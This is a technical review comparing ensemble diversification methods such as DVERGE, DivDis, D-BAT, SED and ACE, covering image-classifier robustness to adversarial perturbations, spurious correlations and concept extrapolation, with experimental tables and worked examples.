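Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. To measure transfer, they picked 1,000 test images that every member classified correctly and attacked each member with 50 gradient steps from five random starts. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.03.

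In the DVERGE ensemble of three, 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another. With ADP, which diversifies the probabilities of the wrong classes, 60% to 70% transferred. With GAL, which penalises aligned gradients, over 80% transferred between two of the three members. *TRS* repeated the comparison in 2021 with perturbations limited to 0.04, and again found low transfer only for DVERGE and its own method.

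The separation was less reliable in larger ensembles. Training with ε = 0.07 instead of 0.03 lowered transfer among three members from 8–10% to 3–6%. Among five members, it lowered transfer for most pairs, but 79% of attacks on the second member still fooled the fourth, and 48% of attacks on the fourth fooled the second. Yang and colleagues don't explain this and use ε = 0.05 for their larger ensembles. Perhaps it is harder to find separate useful patterns for each member of a larger ensemble, but they didn't test this.

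Low transfer alone doesn't show which of the two solutions the members learned, since members that relied on robust features would also resist attacks made against each other. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) tested three DVERGE networks that Yang and colleagues had released. Each network correctly classified about 87% of images perturbed against the others, but attacks made against that network fooled it completely. So DVERGE had mostly given the networks different weaknesses rather than removing them.

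Some of the resistance comes from the individual members, though. When Yang and colleagues always distilled from an early layer instead of a random one, each member became noticeably harder to fool with perturbations of 0.01. Distilling from late layers further reduced how often attacks transferred between members, but the ensembles withstood attacks less well. An ensemble of three kept 50.7% accuracy under transferred attack with an early layer and 32.8% with a late one.

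The models' separate weaknesses could be bugs of single networks, like those behind Nakkiran's perturbations, rather than useful features. Accuracy gives some evidence against this. The DVERGE ensembles classified about 91% of natural images correctly, compared with 77% to 79% for adversarially trained ensembles of the same size. The extra accuracy presumably comes from useful patterns that adversarial training discards. Yang and colleagues did not run the more direct test of training a new network on relabelled images.

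### Accuracy under attack

The next table gives accuracy in per cent, with the three numbers in each cell for ensembles of three, five and eight members.

| Training | Natural images | Transferred attack, 0.03 | Full access, 0.01 | Full access, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 / 93.9 / 94.4 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.1 / 1.8 / 2.8 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| ADP | 92.8 / 93.2 / 93.4 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 9.3 / 11.2 / 12.7 | 0 / 0.1 / 2.5 |
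| GAL | 88.3 / 91.1 / 92.4 | 39.8 / 33.3 / 21.7 | 9.3 / 32.2 / 38.8 | 0 / 0.5 / 0.9 |
| DVERGE | 91.3 / 91.9 / 91.1 | 51.0 / 55.0 / 65.0 | 37.4 / 47.7 / 56.5 | 2.2 / 5.2 / 10.7 |

The transferred attacks came from three ordinary ensembles. Yang and colleagues made 30 perturbed versions of every test image and counted the image as correct only if the defender classified all 30 correctly. By this measure, DVERGE improves with every added member, while GAL gets worse. However, training three members with DVERGE took 10.5 hours on one graphics card, compared with one hour for ordinary training and 7.5 hours for GAL.

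These attackers had not used DVERGE. When Yang and colleagues trained the attacker's ensembles with it too, the accuracy of the defender's eight-member ensemble at 0.03 fell from 65.0% to 32.0%. One plausible reason is that an attack on a DVERGE ensemble has to reverse many different patterns, including some that the defender's members use. If so, two separately trained DVERGE ensembles use largely the same non-robust features, even though each ensemble divides them among its members.

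Against an attacker with full access, the ensemble of eight kept 10.7% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.03 and almost none at larger limits. *TRS* found a similar weakness with other settings. DVERGE kept 63.8% accuracy against a single-step attack with a limit of 0.02, about 20 points more than TRS. Against a 50-step attack with a limit of only 0.01, it kept 37.1%, about 13 points less than TRS. The paper attributes this to DVERGE protecting its members mainly along the directions of their gradients, whereas TRS makes its members smoother in all directions.

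### One perturbation for several weaknesses

An attacker can target several weaknesses with one perturbation, as with members that rely on different single pixels. In the example above, raising both *u* and *w* by 0.04 fools A and B at once. *Learning Robust Kernel Ensembles with Kernel Average Pooling* (2022) suggests that ensembles remain vulnerable partly because their members may learn different non-robust representations and still have common weak spots that an attacker can find.

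Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiment gives an idea of how often this happens. They turned the three released networks into a randomised ensemble, which picks one member at random to classify each image. A standard attack follows the gradient of the members' average loss, so it can end up between two members' weaknesses and fool neither, even when a full step towards one of them would have worked. At a limit of 8/255, about 0.03, this attack left the ensemble with 43.4% accuracy, close to the 45.7% of a single adversarially trained network.

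Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack adds a change aimed at each member in turn, and keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. This lowered the accuracy to 14.9%. Since each of the three members is equally likely to be picked, an average of fewer than 0.5 members classified a perturbed image correctly. Most of the perturbations must therefore have fooled at least two members, and many all three, although few attacks aimed at one member transfer to another.

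Transfer rates are a poor measure of the threat from an attacker who targets several models together. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* proposes measuring the fewest perturbations that together fool a given share of a pool of models. In one of its experiments, twenty digit classifiers were trained on labels from a single teacher network. The number of perturbations needed to fool 85% of them fell substantially, while attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before.

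### Robust features and diverse non-robust ones

Because DVERGE leaves each member fragile, Yang and colleagues also combined it with adversarial training. Each member then minimises

λ Σ *L*ᵢ(*x*′ⱼ, *y*ₛ) + max *L*ᵢ(*x*ₛ + δ, *y*ₛ)

where the sum again runs over the other members and the maximum over all permitted perturbations δ. The first term trains a member against the others' weaknesses, and the second against its own. With eight members and λ = 1, the accuracies in per cent were:

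| Training | Natural images | Transferred, 0.03 | Transferred, 0.07 | Full access, 0.01 | Full access, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 91.1 | 65.0 | 11.2 | 56.5 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 79.4 | 74.9 | 63.9 | 70.9 | 48.9 |
| Both | 85.0 | 76.8 | 57.9 | 72.3 | 40.8 |

Combining DVERGE with adversarial training does better than adversarial training alone on natural images and under weak attacks, but worse under strong ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the ensemble's limited capacity, since learning more robust features leaves its members less room for diverse non-robust ones, and vice versa.

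As evidence, they cite what happens when the balance between the two terms changes. A larger ensemble gives more weight to the first term, because the sum has seven parts when there are eight members and two when there are three. Going from three members to eight raised natural accuracy from 81.4% to 85.0% and lowered full-access accuracy at 0.03 from 44.1% to 40.8%. Halving λ for the ensemble of eight had the opposite effect.

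This is good evidence of a trade-off, but limited capacity may not be the cause. An attacker can reverse any non-robust feature that a member uses, however large the network is. In the example with *v* and *w*, using *w* makes B more accurate and more fragile even though B has plenty of capacity for both features. Separating the two explanations would require training larger networks to see whether the trade-off shrinks, but these experiments used only ResNet-20s.

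Later comparisons mostly test DVERGE together with adversarial training. Deng and Mu probably tested this combined version, because their DVERGE ensemble of eight ResNet-20s had a natural accuracy of 85.1%, close to the 85.0% in the last row above. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, describe their comparison as one of ensemble adversarial training. Both groups used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Deng and Mu set the limit at 8/255, and Li, Guo and colleagues used practically the same limit for their other attacks.

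| Training | Natural, 2023 | AutoAttack, 2023 | Natural, 2025 | AutoAttack, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 85.1 | 39.2 | 85.4 | 44.3 |
| ADP | 82.1 | 35.5 | 84.2 | 36.1 |
| GAL | 80.9 | 36.8 | 79.6 | 34.7 |
| TRS | 83.2 | 9.1 | 80.4 | 39.1 |

DVERGE leads the four methods in both comparisons, although newer methods have overtaken it. One of these, proposed by Li, Guo and colleagues, reached 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.7% natural accuracy. The gap between DVERGE and GAL is much smaller here than in the original tests, presumably because adversarial training now provides most of the robustness. The two results for TRS differ so much that the researchers almost certainly trained it differently.

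### Different weaknesses without different concepts

DVERGE's loss doesn't push the members to learn different concepts. DVERGE always labels a distilled image with its visible class, so the loss rewards every member for predicting that class. If the training photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand, a distilled image of a cow still shows both the cow and the grass. Eight members could therefore all detect grass, each also using different faint patterns, and reach a low loss while few adversarial examples transfer between them.

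Low transfer between accurate networks is therefore no evidence that they have learned different concepts. The experiments also do not show whether DVERGE members ever disagree for visible reasons. Yang and colleagues tested the members on ordinary and perturbed CIFAR-10 images, but not on natural images where several concepts that fit the training labels give different answers.

The results are also only indirect evidence about methods that reward heads for disagreeing on unlabelled photographs. DVERGE forces its members to differ by copying one member's patterns into new images in every batch and training the others against them. Each member also has a whole network in which to develop alternatives. Heads trained to disagree share their lower layers and never see such images. They might use faint patterns to disagree, but they might instead use the animal or the ground if that is easier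 to pick out from the shared layers.

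## DivDis and D-BAT: heads trained to disagree on unlabelled data

DVERGE makes its members differ on images altered during training. DivDis (Lee et al., 2022) and D-BAT (Pagliardini et al., 2022) instead reward members for giving different answers on unaltered target photographs, in the hope that one of them will learn the intended concept. Both methods have learned that concept on datasets where ordinary training fails. Neither team tested whether members also disagree through faint patterns. The suspicion that they do is based on what the two losses reward.

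### DivDis: independent answers

DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate, trains one network with several heads, usually two. Its loss is

Σ (prediction loss of each head on source data) + λ₁ Σ *I*(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σ KL(*p*(ŷᵢ) ‖ *p*(*y*))

The middle sum runs over pairs of heads, and *I* is the mutual information between their answers on the target photographs. The last sum compares how often each head gives each label on the target photographs with a prior *p*(*y*), usually the label frequencies in the source data. KL measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are the same.

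Suppose two heads each call half of the target photographs cows. If they always agree or always give opposite answers, their mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69, because one head's answer reveals the other's. It falls to 0 when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, which here means that they agree on half of the photographs. A head that called every photograph a cow would also have zero mutual information with any other head. To prevent this, the last term adds a penalty, which is 0.69 for such a head when the prior is even.

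After training, DivDis ranks the target photographs by how much the heads disagree on them. A person labels the photographs with the most disagreement, 16 by default, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of these right.

### D-BAT: opposite answers

D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, uses separate networks and trains them in sequence. The first learns from the source labels in the ordinary way. The second minimises

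(prediction loss on source data) + α · average of −ln(*p*₁(0)*p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1)*p*₂(0))

where the average is over target photographs, and *p*₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models disagree if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both models give "cow" a probability of 90%, the penalty is 1.71. It falls to 0.20 if the second model lowers its probability to 10%. With more than two classes, D-BAT groups them into the class that one model predicts and all the rest.

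D-BAT searches for the classifier that disagrees most with the first model on the target photographs while still fitting the source labels. This search is based on a worst-case argument. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some classifier fits both the source labels and the unknown true labels of the target photographs. If so, the first model's error on those photographs can be no larger than its disagreement with the classifier D-BAT searches for.

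D-BAT provably finds a second feature in a very simple case. Two binary features, say colour and shape, both equal the label in the source data, and the target data contain only examples where the two features differ. If the first model predicts from colour, the second must predict from shape.

### What the second model learned

The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on datasets with a complete spurious correlation. The DivDis rows show worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and unintended feature. The D-BAT rows show overall accuracy.

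| Method | Dataset | Intended feature | Unintended feature | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Waterbirds-CC | type of bird | land or water behind it | 7.0 | 82.4 |
| DivDis | CelebA-CC-1 | open mouth | lipstick | 57.0 | 85.6 |
| DivDis | CelebA-CC-3 | wavy hair | high cheekbones | 71.9 | 67.1 |
| DivDis | MultiNLI-CC | whether sentences conflict | negation words | 22.8 | 71.5 |
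| D-BAT | Coloured digits | shape | colour | 12.3 | 90.2 |
| D-BAT | Digit and clothing | clothing | digit | 52.9 | 94.8 |
| D-BAT | Digit and vehicle | vehicle | digit | 50.0 | 73.3 |

The gains are large in every row but one. On Waterbirds-CC, choosing the better of two independently trained networks gave only 36.0%, so the gain came from the diversity objective rather than the extra labels. Removing the term that controls label frequencies lowered DivDis to 77.5%.

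The methods also helped on data that nobody had made ambiguous on purpose. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals, ordinary training reached 80.3% accuracy at the test hospital, while D-BAT reached 93.1% and DivDis 90.4%. Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain, a thin tube that treats it. Among patients without a drain, the classifier's score for ranking sick patients above healthy ones rose only from 0.717 to 0.737.

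A head that correctly classifies at least 82% of every group in Waterbirds-CC must use something that goes with the bird, rather than an unrelated faint pattern such as camera noise. It might use faint traces of the bird's plumage, but it would still classify natural photographs by bird. The accuracies are therefore good evidence that the second head's predictions followed the intended concept in these cases. But the datasets make that outcome likely, since each has a prominent second feature and most of the target sets vary it separately from the first.

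### Why off-manifold directions earn nothing

Both losses compare answers on real inputs, so off-manifold differences and copied channels don't reduce either loss. Lee and colleagues treat two classifiers as equivalent if they give the same answer on every target example. The earlier pair *x*₁ + *x*₃ and *x*₁ − *x*₃ incurs no gradient penalty, but the two classifiers give the same answers on real inputs. Their mutual information is therefore as high as possible, and both methods penalise them fully.

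The four-tile collages fit this account. Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, so the gradient penalty applied to four times as many pixels. With the small collages, 16 networks trained with the penalty in their own implementation reached 86.3% on house numbers and 65.9% on clothing. With the larger collages, no network did noticeably better than chance on anything except the digit. DivDis with four heads hardly changed, scoring 73.0% on house numbers and 69.2% on clothing. Both methods did poorly on the vehicles.

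The protection covers only directions along which the target data do not vary. Suppose a marker *m* is 0 in every source photograph and 1 in every target photograph, perhaps because a different camera took them. Let *s* be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. If the first model computes *s*, a second model that computes *s*(1 − 2*m*) gives the same answers on the source data and the opposite answers on all the target data. It gets the full D-BAT reward but has learned to use only the grass or sand and the marker. DivDis would reward a reversal on half of the target photographs if the marker were 1 only in that half, but it doesn't reward a complete reversal.

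Pagliardini and colleagues describe this failure in general terms, saying that D-BAT does not produce diverse features if telling source from target data is easier than learning those features. They add that large networks can find such shortcuts more easily, which is one reason they gave disagreement a weight of only 0.000001 on Camelyon17. They do not say whether the shortcuts are visible.

The D-BAT paper also describes an attempt to do without target photographs by searching near each training example for a small change on which the two models disagree. This worked for points on a plane but not for deep networks on complex inputs, because an imperceptible perturbation that produces disagreement is nearly always available. The paper gives no figures for this, but the remark shows that D-BAT uses natural target data partly to avoid this problem.

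### A faint coordinate that satisfies DivDis

Heads trained this way can still disagree by using a faint pattern. In an invented example, each photograph has a visible feature *s* and a faint coordinate *t* = 0.01*u*, where *s* and *u* are each +1 or −1. In the source data, *s* and *u* both equal the label. In the target data, they are independent, and each of their four combinations makes up a quarter of the photographs.

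If one head predicts the sign of *s* and the other predicts the sign of *t*, both fit every source label. On the target data, the two heads agree on half of the photographs, their predictions have zero mutual information, and each head splits its predictions evenly between the two labels. All three terms of the DivDis loss are therefore at their minimum.

If we replace *t* with a second visible feature *v*, which is +1 or −1 and behaves just like *u*, the heads' answers follow exactly the same pattern. The DivDis loss depends only on those answers, so its value is also the same. But a change of 0.02 in *t* can reverse the head that uses it, while reversing a head that uses *v* takes a change of 2.

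The proof for D-BAT has the same gap. Its features are binary and have no size, so "shape" could just as well be the sign of *t*. The theorem guarantees that the second model will use the other feature, but not that a person could see that feature.

A faint pattern helps a head disagree only if it doesn't always occur together with the feature the other head uses. A faint texture in a cow's coat appears wherever the cow does. In photographs of cows on sand, a head that uses this texture will disagree with one that uses the ground, and a person looking at the photographs will see the animal as the explanation. Disagreements that a person can't explain require a pattern that is correlated with neither the animal nor the ground in the target data, as the noise of different cameras might be.

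### Why training may still prefer the visible concept

The two solutions have equal DivDis losses, but the one that reads *v* is easier to reach. A head that reads *t* needs a weight 100 times larger to be as confident as a head that reads *v*, so a penalty on squared weights is 10,000 times larger. Each step of gradient descent also changes the output of a head that reads *t* 10,000 times less, because the small value of *t* shrinks both the change in the weight and the effect of that change.

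With the weight decay of 0.0001 that Pagliardini and colleagues used for photographs, and without the diversity terms, a linear head that uses *v* would settle at a weight of about 7 and give the right source label a probability of 99.9%. One that uses *t* would settle at a weight of about 40 and a probability of only 60%. Its margin, the distance from a typical example to the point where the head's prediction changes, would also be 100 times smaller. If *v* exists, training would therefore lead a linear head to use it rather than *t*.

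The argument is weaker for deep networks. Several layers can share the amplification, and with three layers the ratio between the weight penalties falls from 10,000 to about 22. Many image networks also rescale their channels between layers, so a pattern that starts small may not stay small. In the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, networks trained on next-class images mostly relied on faint patterns, even though a visible rule would also have fitted the labels.

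Pretraining could make the heads either more or less likely to rely on faint, non-robust patterns. A network that has already learned to recognise animals gives the heads a strong animal signal, which they can use with small weights. But ordinary pretraining also amplifies useful faint patterns, and DivDis keeps training the shared layers, which can amplify more of them.

### Each loss has its own best target data

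Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, study how much the result depends on the target data and the network. They begin with points in a square. The intended rule separates left from right, and the unintended rule separates top from bottom. The source data lie in the two quadrants where the rules agree. They assume that the first classifier has learned the unintended rule and ask which straight boundary the second will choose. To compare the two methods' losses fairly, they train the DivDis classifiers one after the other, as in D-BAT.

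| Target points on which the rules agree | Second classifier with D-BAT | Second classifier with DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| None | intended rule | diagonal mixture of the two rules |
| Half | reversal of the first classifier | intended rule |

When the rules never agree, the intended rule is the opposite of the first classifier on the target data. D-BAT rewards this, but DivDis penalises it as maximal dependence and instead learns a diagonal boundary whose predictions match the first classifier's half of the time. Pagliardini and colleagues had already used this case to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure. When the rules agree on half of the points, however, D-BAT goes wrong because it penalises agreement even where the first classifier is right. If the penalty's weight is large enough, it overrides the source labels.

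The same pattern appeared on images that join a digit to a car or a truck. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the target data moved away from each method's best case, and tuning the weight of the diversity term didn't compensate for the drop. The differences were smaller on photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was the intended feature and gender the unintended one. D-BAT scored 84.6% when the features never matched in the target data and 82.8% when they matched half the time. The sequential DivDis scored 84.8% and 86.1%.

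A mismatch may also make the DivDis loss favour faint patterns more. In the example with *s*, *v* and *t*, *v* could be the opposite of *s* in all the target photographs, while *t* stays independent of both. A head that reads *v* would then have a mutual information of 0.69 with a head that reads *s*, and a head that reads *t* would have 0. The loss therefore strictly favours the invisible feature, and only the difficulty of learning that feature could keep a head from using it. Benoit and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from the loss they analyse.

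### The network decides which second concept appears

Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement alone guarantees very little. For *N* target examples, there can be 2*N* − 1 classifiers such that no two agree on more than half of the examples and none is right on more than half. If the true labels of four photographs are 0000, for example, the seven classifiers could answer 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 and 1111. A network flexible enough to produce any labels could satisfy the diversity objective with these answers and never find the true labels. Since DivDis and D-BAT often succeed with only two members, something other than the loss must help them find the right classifier.

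They kept the data fixed and changed the architecture and the pretraining to see how much the network matters. Office-Home contains images of 65 kinds of everyday objects, with clip art and product pictures for training and ordinary photographs for testing. The table shows some of the results in per cent. The Waterbirds-CC figures are worst-group accuracy, and the D-BAT figures are for its second model.

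| Network | Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis | Office-Home, D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained on labels | 70.5 | 67.7 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained on labels | 22.7 | 57.2 | 70.7 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially pretrained | 47.1 | 49.7 | 51.4 | 55.5 |
| ResNet-50, not pretrained | 25.0 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 9.5 |

Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no network was best on both datasets. The 70.5% for DivDis is lower than the original 82.4%, probably because Benoit and colleagues used another version of the dataset and turned off the random changes to training images.

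On Waterbirds-CC with the second-best network, adding heads did not help DivDis. It scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, and its performance dropped with 64. This may be partly because the dataset has two obvious concepts. On the four-tile collages, which have four, Lee and colleagues raised accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1% by going from two heads to four.

### Rules that networks learn and people do not recognise

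The counterweight from training helps only if networks learn human concepts more easily than the alternatives, and for some alternatives they do not. Benoit and colleagues tested several ways of dividing the CIFAR-10 photographs into two classes that match no human category. The divisions came from earlier work, which had used an optimisation procedure to search for divisions that networks learn consistently. Consistency is measured by an agreement score, the share of unseen images on which two networks agree after training from different random starts on the same labels. These divisions scored higher than the intended one.

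One division of the photographs suited a simple fully connected network, and another suited a ResNet-18. The training set contained only photographs on which both divisions matched the intended label. In each of two target sets, the intended label was always the opposite of one division and independent of the other.

| Division that the intended label reverses | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
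|---|---|---|
| The one that suits the fully connected network | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one that suits the ResNet-18 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

These are D-BAT accuracies, and guessing would give 50%. The first model learns the division that suits its architecture. If the intended label is the opposite of that division in the target data, disagreeing everywhere leads the second model to the intended label. Otherwise, disagreeing does little to help it find that label. Changing only the unlabelled photographs swapped which architecture succeeded.

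Benoit and colleagues also examined what the second model had learned when it missed the intended label. On CIFAR-10, D-BAT and DivDis classified only 60.1% and 57.3% of test photographs correctly, but the divisions they found had agreement scores of 0.82 and 0.81, close to the intended division's 0.83 and far above the 0.63 of random labels. On Waterbirds, networks without pretraining had agreement scores of 0.89 and 0.91, although their worst-group accuracies were below 30%.

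The members had found regular divisions that other networks could learn, so their disagreement was not random and is unlikely to have come from quirks of a single network. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing a diversity objective met on natural images without the intended concept. It still isn't evidence of faint patterns, because the divisions might follow colour, brightness or coarse texture, which people can see even if they would never sort by them. The intended label on CIFAR-10 was also an artificial grouping of ten classes into two sets of five, so a method could miss it and still have found something meaningful.

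### Disagreement on ImageNet

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, tried to bring disagreement to ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Suitable target data are hard to define at that scale, so their method, SED, asks members to disagree on difficult training images instead. It multiplies the D-BAT penalty for each image by

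(ensemble's loss on the image) / (average loss in the batch)²

Early in training, when the average loss might be 4, a typical image gets a weight of 0.25. Later, if the average has fallen to 0.5, a typical image gets a weight of 2 and an image with a loss of 3 gets 12. To save time, SED compares one random pair of members per batch and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained vision transformer.

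DivDis and D-BAT produced little diversity in this setting. On slightly corrupted ImageNet photographs, five-member ensembles trained with either method gave an average of 1.04 different answers per image, compared with 1.09 for independently trained members. Rubinstein and colleagues used ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, as the target data for both methods. One possible reason for the low diversity is that the frozen layers limited how much the members could differ.

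SED produced much more disagreement, but some of it was uninformative. The version that best detected corrupted images gave five different answers on every ordinary validation photograph, with 1.0% accuracy. Its members had met the diversity objective by no longer fitting the labels. A milder version kept 82.9% accuracy and gave 1.36 different answers per ordinary photograph, but 4.68 per photograph of plants and animals from outside the 1,000 classes. None of the classes is correct for those photographs, so the disagreement is useful as a warning but is little evidence about concepts.

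On ImageNet-R, averaging five SED members gave 48.7% accuracy, compared with 44.7% for a single model, 45.2% for D-BAT and 41.8% for DivDis. However, the best single member of the SED ensemble was only about as good as the best member of an ordinary ensemble. A member that had learned a clearly better concept would probably have scored higher.

Rubinstein and colleagues also show the five ImageNet-R pictures on which the ensemble members disagreed most. One is labelled "cowboy hat", but "comic book" would be just as fair given the picture's style, so a person can name the reason for the disagreement. Five pictures are too few to show how often people can do this.

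### Testing what the heads use

Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that matter most to a model's answer, to the joined images of digits and vehicles. One head depended on the digit and the other on the vehicle. This confirms that the heads use different parts of the image, but Grad-CAM would highlight the same region whether the vehicle head used the shape of the cab or a faint pattern in the vehicle.

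An adversarially trained backbone should contain fewer non-robust features, so using one might show how much the heads rely on them. In the table of networks above, that backbone did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 with both methods on both datasets. This is only weak evidence that non-robust features help the heads find the intended concept, because the backbone was trained against changes with a Euclidean length of only 0.05. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, such a change shifts each value by about 0.03 of a brightness level, so the training probably removed few of these features. Benoit and colleagues also report only accuracy, which doesn't show which features the heads used.

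None of these experiments tests the heads with adversarial attacks, and such a test alone would reveal little about whether they rely on non-robust features to disagree. Ordinary classifiers are fragile too, and an attack would also change the prediction of a head that uses both the animal and some faint patterns.

A more informative test would show people some of the target photographs on which two heads disagree, sorted by the second head's answer, and ask them to sort the rest the same way. If they succeeded, the difference between the groups would be visible to people, though the head might also use other features.

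If people failed, the next-class experiment could be adapted to look for faint patterns. Researchers would alter each target photograph imperceptibly until the second head reversed its answer, label it with the new answer, and train a fresh network on the altered photographs. On unaltered photographs, this network would mostly agree with the second head if it had learned from faint patterns, and mostly contradict it if it had learned from visible content. Running the same test on the first head would show whether the diversity objective had increased the reliance on faint patterns or ordinary training already produces as much.

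## ACE: selective disagreement and concept extrapolation

DivDis works best when two concepts are independent in the target photographs, and D-BAT works best when they never match. An engineer with unlabelled photographs seldom knows which case applies. ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation by Daniels and colleagues, needs only a lower bound on how often the concepts disagree. It trains heads to disagree confidently, but only on the target photographs where they are already closest to disagreeing. This reduces the incentive to use faint patterns, but may strengthen a faint difference that arose by accident.

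### Concepts that come apart

In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use "concept extrapolation" to mean safely extending a concept defined in one context to a more general one. The extension is needed because the features or concepts behind a goal can break down as circumstances change, which Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the ACE paper, calls model splintering. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he gives the example of training images in which every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". The expression and the text match until an image shows a smiling face with the word "sad".

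Daniels and colleagues study a narrower version of the problem, in which the source labels match a human concept perfectly and the task is to reproduce that concept on the target data without target labels. When a spurious correlation is complete, the source labels fit more than one concept, so the researchers aim for one classifier per concept. A person can then choose among the classifiers using a few labels.

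*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier example of such a choice, using ACE in a simple platform game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training and in a random place afterwards. An ordinary agent kept running to the right and got the coin in 59.1% of new levels, compared with 55.5% for a fixed policy of moving right. From unlabelled images of 50 new levels, ACE produced two hypotheses about the reward, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person who saw one typical image for each could choose between them with a single bit of information. With the coin hypothesis selected, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two hypotheses, with no human answer, got it in 65.4%.

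### One update on four photographs

ACE calls the share of target examples on which the concepts disagree the mix rate. The engineer sets a lower bound on it, r̄. Let 1 stand for "cow" and 0 for "camel". Two heads can disagree in two ways, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and by default ACE divides the bound evenly between them. In a batch of *N* target photographs, it selects the *k* = *N*r̄/2 photographs (rounded down) with the highest value of *p*₁(1)*p*₂(0), and another *k* with the highest value of *p*₁(0)*p*₂(1). The target loss is

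average over the (1, 0) selection of [−ln *p*₁(1) − ln *p*₂(0)] + average over the (0, 1) selection of [−ln *p*₁(0) − ln *p*₂(1)]

ACE multiplies this by a weight and adds both heads' ordinary prediction loss on the source data.

Suppose a batch has four photographs and r̄ = 0.5, so *k* = 1. The second and third columns give each head's probability for "cow".

| Photograph | Head 1 | Head 2 | *p*₁(1)*p*₂(0) | *p*₁(0)*p*₂(1) |
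|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| Camel on sand | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| Cow on sand | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.330 | 0.180 |
| Camel on grass | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.158 | 0.358 |

ACE selects the cow on sand for (1, 0) and the camel on grass for (0, 1), giving a target loss of 1.11 + 1.03 = 2.14. For simplicity, we apply a gradient step of size 1 directly to each head's log-odds. The two heads' probabilities move to 0.69 and 0.34 for the cow on sand and to 0.28 and 0.66 for the camel on grass, and the loss falls to 1.53. Head 1 is becoming an animal classifier and head 2 a ground classifier. The target loss does not act on the cow on grass or the camel on sand, where the heads rightly agree. D-BAT's penalty would be 1.97 for the cow on grass and only 0.67 for the cow on sand, so it would push hardest on a photograph where both concepts give the same answer.

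In the experiments, each batch for the image datasets had 64 target photographs, and the bound rose gradually from zero during training. When one kind of disagreement is more common than the other, a variant of ACE pools both kinds and selects the most likely disagreements.

### What the loss leaves open

Daniels and colleagues prove that two heads that reproduce the two concepts exactly get a target loss of zero, the lowest possible, as long as the bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than its true rate. The DivDis loss has this property only when the concepts are independent, and the D-BAT loss only when they always disagree. But the property doesn't rule out other solutions. They note that ordinary training, which has no diversity term, has it too, because it never penalises the correct pair of heads.

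The faint coordinate *t* that satisfied DivDis also satisfies ACE. A head that uses *t* disagrees with one that uses the visible feature *s* on a quarter of the target photographs in each direction, so the target loss can reach zero with any bound up to 0.5.

ACE does remove one incentive to use *t*. When a second visible feature *v* is always the opposite of *s* in the target data, DivDis penalises the pair that reads *s* and *v*, but not the pair that reads *s* and *t*. ACE gives both pairs a loss of zero, so training can favour *v* because *t* is fainter and harder to learn.

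A low bound, however, makes it easier to satisfy the objective with an irrelevant feature. Suppose both heads detect grass, but head 2 reverses its answer whenever a faint marker is present. The marker appears in none of the source photographs and a tenth of the target photographs, and half of those marked photographs show grass. The heads then disagree on 5% of the target photographs in each direction, which is enough to satisfy ACE with a bound of 0.1. D-BAT would still penalise their agreement on the other 90%.

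### Do confident answers favour human concepts?

Daniels and colleagues give a reason to expect better solutions than these. Training each head towards definite answers should push its decision boundary into regions of the representation (the numbers that the shared layers compute) that contain few photographs. If the boundaries between human concepts also lie in such regions, the heads should learn those concepts instead of mixtures of them. They base this assumption on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that many different learners arrive at the same concepts because those concepts reflect how the world is organised.

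Shu, Bui and colleagues explain in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) that a classifier that can change its answer abruptly may be confident about every photograph even when its boundary runs right beside them. They add a term, called virtual adversarial training, that penalises the classifier if a small shift of the input changes its answer. *Virtual Adversarial Training in Feature Space to Improve Unsupervised Video Domain Adaptation* (2020) suggests that data in a large feature space are likely to be so sparse that many wrongly placed boundaries would still give confident answers. Adding a reward for confidence brought no improvement in its experiments.

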